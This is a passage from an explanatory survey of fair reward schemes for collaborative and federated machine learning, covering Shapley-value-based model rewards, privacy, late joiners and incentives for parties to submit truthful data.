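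Rewards follow the 2020 rule, but the mediator now lowers a model's quality by weakening the likelihood instead of adding noise. The likelihood is the part of Bayes' rule that carries the evidence from the data, and the mediator raises it to a power κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 only the prior is left, and at κ = 1 the party gets the full model. For the models in the paper, this means multiplying the summaries and the record counts by κ, so at κ = 0.5, 100 records count as 50. The mediator finds the κ that gives the right reward value and sends the party samples from the resulting "tempered" distribution. Each sample is one plausible setting of the parameters, and the party averages its predictions over them.

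The experuments used three parties and three datasets: artificial regression data, Californian house prices and data on 614 patients, some with diabetes. Parties 1 and 3 kept ε at 0.2, while party 2's varied from 0.004 to 12.5. As party 2 raised ε, weakening its privacy, its Shapley value went from the lowest to the highest, although party 3 had more data. When the mediator treated the noisy summaries as exact, party 2 instead earned more by adding more noise on two of the datasets. So the incentive works only if the mediator accounts for the noise.

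Sim and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted test data. As party 2 strengthened its privacy, the model it could train from its own noisy summary got worse much faster than its reward model, so collaboration helped most when privacy was strong. At the same reward value, tempering gave better and more consistent predictions than adding noise. Privacy at ε = 1 reduced the value of the pooled housing data from 28.4 to 18.0. The main experiments used ρ = 0.2, at which a party with half the largest Shapley value still gets 87% of the largest reward. A mediator that wanted to discourage strong privacy more firmly would need a higher ρ.

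### Rewards during training

Most neural networks have no short summary of this kind. Federated learning is another way to train them without collecting the data. In each round, the mediator (usually called the server) sends out the current model, each party trains it briefly on its own data and returns the changes, and the mediator averages these changes into a new model. Degrading the final model would be pointless, since every party normally receives the full model in every round and so already has a good one. Parties can also leave before the end, so any reward has to arrive during training.

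Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, value a coalition's update by how closely its direction matches that of everyone's combined update. This needs no validation set. The mediator approximates the Shapley values by comparing each party's update with the combined one. It then sends each party the combined update with some of the smallest changes set to zero, removing more for parties with lower scores. In one test, five parties had 600 MNIST images each, and three of them had wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images. The mediator removed on average 35%, 68% and 83% of the changes for these three, and under 4% for the other two. The three parties ended up with worse models, in the same order. However, wrong labels are an easy case. A party with accurate but unusual data could also pull in a different direction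 from the majority, much as the Bs did under MMD. Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Aequa*, later rewarded smaller contributors with a narrower version of a shared network instead.

Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, leave the measure of contribution open and vary how many of the others' updates each party receives. With 50 parties, one that contributes a quarter of the maximum gets the average of its own update and 13 randomly chosen others, or 25 others if the mediator picks a more generous setting. Wu and colleagues found that in this basic version, parties with poor models send back poor updates, which hold back even the best contributor. They therefore give each party a small chance, in every round, of receiving a common reference model. They prove that all parties then eventually approach the best model,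 with larger contributors closer to it at any given time, though the proof assumes a simpler loss function than neural networks have. They compared five methods in 29 settings by the share of parties whose models were at least as accurate as what they could train alone. Theirs was best or tied for best in 24, and Xu and colleagues' in 7. In the hardest setting, where each party had only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, their method's share was only 46%. Giving out the reference model also weakens the incentive to contribute, because a free-rider that is willing to wait can still get a good model. In one test, a 1% chance of receiving the reference model reduced the correlation between the parties' final accuracy and the accuracy they could reach alone, which stood in for their contribution, from 0.88 to 0.61.

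## 2025 and 2026: late joiners, false data and a challenge to the axioms

Most of the schemes so far assume that all parties join at the start and submit their real data. Two recent papers from Low's group each drop one of these assumptions.

### Rewards for joining early

Hospitals may need different amounts of time to clean their records and get patients' consent, and some may prefer to wait until a collaboration looks likely to succeed. In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue that a party that joins early should earn more for the same data, because it takes a greater risk and encourages others to join. (The first author, Jiangwei Chen, is not the Chen who wrote the 2020 dissertation.) In their setting, the mediator collects data until the model reaches a target accuracy, then hands out all the rewards at once.

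This conflicts with symmetry, which requires equal rewards for equally useful data. Chen and colleagues therefore apply symmetry and strict desirability only to parties that join at the same time. They then add three conditions:

- Necessity: if a coalition is worthless unless it includes both of two parties, those two get equal rewards, whenever they joined.
- Time-based monotonicity: joining earlier never lowers a party's reward, if nothing else changes.
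- Time-based strict monotonicity: joining earlier raises a party's reward if its data and that of some earlier joiners are worth more together than separately.

Necessity protects parties such as a specialist hospital whose data is essential to the others. If the hospital's reward shrank toward zero over time, it would have less and less reason to join.

The obvious rule, dividing each party's Shapley value by one plus its joining time, can leave a late joiner with less than it could achieve alone. Suppose two parties' data is worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together, and party 2 joins at time 0 and party 1 at time 4. Both Shapley values are 0.5, so party 1 receives 0.5/5 = 0.1, half of what it could achieve alone.

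Chen and colleagues propose two other methods. The first treats each time step as a separate collaboration among the parties that have joined by then. A party that hasn't joined yet is credited with the value of its own data. The final reward is a weighted average over all steps, where the parameter β sets how much the early steps count. With equal weights (β = 1), party 1 gets 0.2 for each of four steps and 0.5 for the fifth, an average of 0.26.

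The second method discounts only the value that comes from pooling, which is 0.6 in this example. It multiplies that value by e^(−γt), where t is the time when the last party involved joined, and then calculates Shapley values as usual. At γ = 0.5, the 0.6 shrinks to about 0.08 and party 1 gets 0.24.

Both methods guarantee party 1 at least 0.2. However, party 2, which joined at the start, also gets only 0.26 or 0.24. Two parties share the loss from a delay equally, so the early one earns no more than an equally valuable late one. The conditions allow this because strict monotonicity compares a party's reward only with what the same party would have got by joining at another time.

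An early joiner does better than a late one only if it has another party to work with in the meantime. Suppose three parties' data is worth 1 alone, 3 in any pair and 6 all together, and party 3 joins one step after the others. With equal weights, parties 1 and 2 get 1.75 each and party 3 gets 1.5. Without the delay, each would have received 2. Chen and colleagues explain that the early parties get less because they benefit from the late party's data for a shorter time. But the mediator gives out the models only at the end, so no party could have used one earlier.

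Both methods also require that pooled data be worth at least the sum of its parts, but information gain has diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by valuing a coalition's data at what the pool would lose without it. The values 7, 5 and 8 from the earlier example become 3, 1 and 8, while the Shapley values remain 5 and 3. Individual rationality is then easier for the mediator to satisfy, since party 2's reward need only be worth 1 on the new scale. In practice the mediator still trains each party's model on all of that party's own data, so the model contains at least as much information as the party had.

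The experiments had three parties, and only party 1 joined late. On artificial data, party 1's contribution was worth slightly more than party 2's and about twice as much as party 3's. With β = 1 or γ = 0.5, party 1's reward fell below party 2's if it joined at time 3 or later, but stayed above party 3's. On the California housing data, where the contributions differed more, the order of the rewards never changed. On images of handwritten digits, the reward values fell with delay as intended, but the models' predictions worsened unevenly. Chen and colleagues set the joining times themselves, so these tests don't show whether the rewards would persuade anyone to join sooner.

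### False data

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2020 scheme rewards parties for duplicating their data, because information gain counts every copy as a new measurement. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, party 1 has four measurements, party 2 has one and ρ is 0.5, so party 2's reward is worth about 0.51. Now suppose party 2 submits its measurement three times.

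1. The mediator values party 2's data at ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69 and the pool at ½ ln 8 ≈ 1.04.
2. The Shapley values are about 0.58 and 0.46, instead of 0.68 and 0.22.
3. Party 2's reward value is (0.46/0.58)^0.5 × 1.04 ≈ 0.93.

The five real measurements are worth only 0.90 together, so part of this reward is fictitious. The rest is a real gain, because the mediator adds less noise to party 1's data. Party 2 now gets as much information from that data as from 2.5 clean measurements, up from 0.77.

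Party 1 gets a worse model as a result. The model gives triple weight to one measurement, and its estimate has an expected squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.17 if the data had been honest. Party 1 would have had an error of 0.20 using only its own four measurements, so it would have done better to stay out, although its reward is nominally worth 1.04.

Other schemes from the group have similar weaknesses. In the privacy scheme, a party can raise its value by inflating its summary. Sim and colleagues add that a party in Xu and colleagues' federated learning scheme can improve its score by leaving out its unusual data and submitting only the most common class.

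Their remedy is to base the value function on something that the parties don't know. The mediator holds a secret validation set T and values a coalition's data at

v(C) = log p(T | C's data) − log p(T)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the validation data. The value is high if C's data makes the model better at predicting T. Duplicates make the model too confident, which lowers the score when its predictions miss.

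A party that doesn't know T can only predict it from its own data. If it submits that data, the mediator's model makes the same predictions. If it submits data that leads to different predictions, its expected value falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is never negative. In the measurement example, with one hidden measurement as the validation set, party 2's expected Shapley value is 0.079 if it is honest and 0.038 if it submits three copies.

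Zheng and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that this value function rewards honesty when each party's payment depends only on its own data, but such payments ignore overlap between parties' data. In one test by Sim and colleagues, party A had 400 data points, party B had 300 different ones, and party C had 250 drawn from A's. On its own, C's data was worth slightly more than B's (0.135 against 0.131), but its Shapley value was lower (0.042 against 0.049).

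Shapley values are harder to protect because they depend on other parties' data. The proof uses the fact that a Shapley value is a weighted sum of coalition values. A party's submission affects only the coalitions that include it. If the party believes the others are honest, being honest maximizes the expected value of each of those coalitions. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, so no party expects to gain by cheating alone. Sim and colleagues argue that every party would prefer this equilibrium to any other because it gives the largest total reward. But a larger total doesn't guarantee each party a larger reward, so some party might still prefer another equilibrium.

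The proof also requires the parties to agree on a Bayesian model and a prior, and to believe that the validation data fits that model. Each party may submit only one dataset, so the mediator has to check identities. "True" data means data that captures what the party knows, not necessarily the raw records. A hospital may remove outliers or add rotated copies of its scans without counting as dishonest.

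The biggest drawback is the return of the validation set, which the 2020 scheme was designed to avoid. Parties that could not agree on a validation set would now have to accept one they may not see.

Sim and colleagues offer a version without a central validation set, in which the mediator holds back part of each party's data and uses it to score the others. This weakens symmetry, because two equally useful parties are scored on different data and can get different rewards. It also lets a dishonest party hurt the others, since its false data becomes part of their test. In the experiments, one party reduced the other two parties' rewards this way, but also reduced its own.

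### Tests of cheating

The main experiments used artificial data and real data on heart disease, power-plant output and images of blood cells, each divided among three parties. One party tried five ways of cheating while the others were honest:

- submitting only half of its data
- adding errors to the outputs, such as wrong diagnoses
- submitting three copies of everything
- inventing mislabelled data unlike any it had
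- adding noise to the inputs

Honesty gave the party its highest average Shapley value on every dataset except the blood cells, where duplication did slightly better. Sim and colleagues attribute this to a prior that was too uncertain, so the extra confidence from duplication helped. In a further test with six parties on the same images, duplication again did better, by 1.167 to 1.160, although Sim and colleagues write in the caption that honesty won. With 20 parties on the artificial data, honesty and duplication were practically tied. These results matter because duplication is the easiest of the five to carry out and sometimes does not lower the party's value.

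Cheating could also benefit a party when the assumptions failed badly. If the validation set was very noisy, a party could do better by submitting less data or noisier data, because the resulting model was less confident. If another party's data contained many errors, a party could do better by duplicating its own data to outweigh them.

### Why the proof does not cover model rewards

The mechanism pays the parties in money. The 2020 rule divides each party's Shapley value by the largest one, φ*. False data lowers the party's expected Shapley value, but it can also lower φ*. Sim and colleagues can prove only that honesty maximizes the party's expected Shapley value divided by the expected φ*. This is not the same as maximizing its expected reward, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages.

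The 2020 scheme's rule that someone always gets the best model also conflicts with giving every party a reason to be honest, and no better proof could remove that conflict. A party that is sure to be the largest contributor gets the best model whether it submits all of its data or just enough to stay ahead, so it has no strict reason to be honest. Individual rationality can also cause problems, because if the mediator guarantees every party a positive payment, a party with no data can collect it by submitting random numbers.

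The mediator could instead choose the divisor beforehand, for instance from past collaborations, and cap the rewards at the value of the best model. Honesty then still gives a party its highest reward, but cheating can earn as much if the cap applies. In one test, a party that duplicated its data reached the cap and got the same reward as if it had been honest.

A party can also lie about what its data cost. Wang and colleagues address this with a menu of contracts designed so that each party does best by choosing the one meant for its true cost. In one simulation, the highest cost per unit of data was 0.5, 500 times the lowest. The parties with that cost contributed 104.3 units, which cost them about 52.2, and got a model worth 52.2. Wang and colleagues present this as a benefit for small players, but they also prove that the best contract for the mediator leaves the highest-cost parties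 no better off than if they had stayed out.

### A different measure of contribution

Filter and colleagues, at the University of Hamburg, question the Shapley value itself. They keep the 2020 rule with its setting ρ, but measure by what *factor* a party improves a coalition, instead of by how much. A party's contribution to coalition C is

v(C with the party)/v(C) − 1

and it counts as zero if the party joins first. As with the Shapley value, they average this over all joining orders. They prove that the resulting rewards meet slightly weakened versions of the 2020 conditions, and conclude that those conditions do not single out the Shapley value.

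Their motivating example doesn't work. They compare a party that raises a model's accuracy from 10% to 20% with one that raises it from 90% to 92%, and write that the Shapley value would reward the second more. But the first improvement is larger in both absolute and relative terms, at 10 percentage points against 2. Comparing a rise from 10% to 15% with one from 80% to 90% would have made their point.

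The new measure also makes a large difference in the 7/5/8 example:

| | Shapley value | Ratio-based value |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1's contribution | 5 | 0.3 |
| Party 2's contribution | 3 | 0.071 |
| Party 2's reward at ρ = 1 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Highest ρ with individual rationality | 0.92 | 0.33 |

Filter and colleagues expect their ratio-based rule to give small contributors more than the Shapley rule does, and they report this result from a simulation with seven parties. In the simulation, party 1's data is worth √1, party 2's √2 and so on, and a coalition's data is worth the square root of the sum of its members' numbers. But their published formula gives the opposite result. At ρ = 1, the smallest party, whose own data is worth 1, gets about 0.7 under the ratio-based rule and about 1.2 under the Shapley rule. When data overlaps, a small party adds the most value if it joins first, and the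 ratio-based rule doesn't count that.

The formula fails if two parties hold identical data. Neither party's data improves on the other's, so both contributions are zero and the rule divides zero by zero. Changing the formula would not help, because their version of the uselessness condition requires both parties to get nothing, while weak efficiency requires one of them to get the best model.

Their conclusion about the axioms still holds, for a simpler reason. The Shapley value is one of the semivalues, which are weighted averages of a party's contributions to coalitions, with weights that depend only on the coalition's size. Sim and colleagues note that every semivalue with positive weights for all sizes meets the same kind of fairness conditions. The classical theory singles out the Shapley value by also requiring that the shares add up to the value of the pool, and the 2020 scheme dropped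 that requirement.

A semivalue that puts more weight on small coalitions makes a party's reward less vulnerable to other parties' false data, but also less responsive to what the others contribute. At the extreme, the mediator rewards each party only for the value of its own data. Honesty is then each party's best strategy whatever the others do, but overlap between the parties' data no longer affects the rewards, and they are not fair in the 2020 sense.

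### Reception and practical use

Outside researchers have mostly accepted the reward framework and argued about how to measure contributions. Filter and colleagues adopted nearly all of it, and Tastan and colleagues' *Aequa* also gives parties models of different quality. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) credits the 2020 paper with adapting the Shapley value to rewards that can be copied, but argues that both the original and the scaled Shapley value violate an additional axiom it calls balanced reciprocity.

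None of these papers documents a real data-sharing scheme that uses the method. Chen and colleagues mention X-Road, a secure data-exchange platform used in over 20 countries, only as evidence that organisations are willing to share data.

Ng See-Kiong of NUS has led the closest thing to a practical project, with funding from AI Singapore. According to AI Singapore's *Creating Better Machine Learning Models through Sharing*, it began in 2021 and was to last four years. Ng believes that organisations would rather share trained models than raw data, and that those that contribute more, or sooner, should benefit more. The team also wanted to let parties withdraw their data and to keep records for settling disputes. It hoped to build a platform and test it with data from industry partners, but the article reports no results from a test.

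Hu and colleagues, including Ng and Low, work out rewards for this kind of sharing. Each party's model labels a set of public examples, and the mediator combines the labels. A party's contribution is its model's average weight in the combination, which is also its Shapley value, so the mediator doesn't have to evaluate every coalition. The party is rewarded with the combined labels for some of the examples, which it can use to improve its own model. It can also buy more labels, and the money goes to the other parties. If two parties have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the second starts with labels for 40% of the examples, before any scaling, and a payment of 0.3 gets it another 50%. Hu and colleagues prove only that joining won't make a party's model worse by more than a certain margin, but they report that no party's model got worse in practice.
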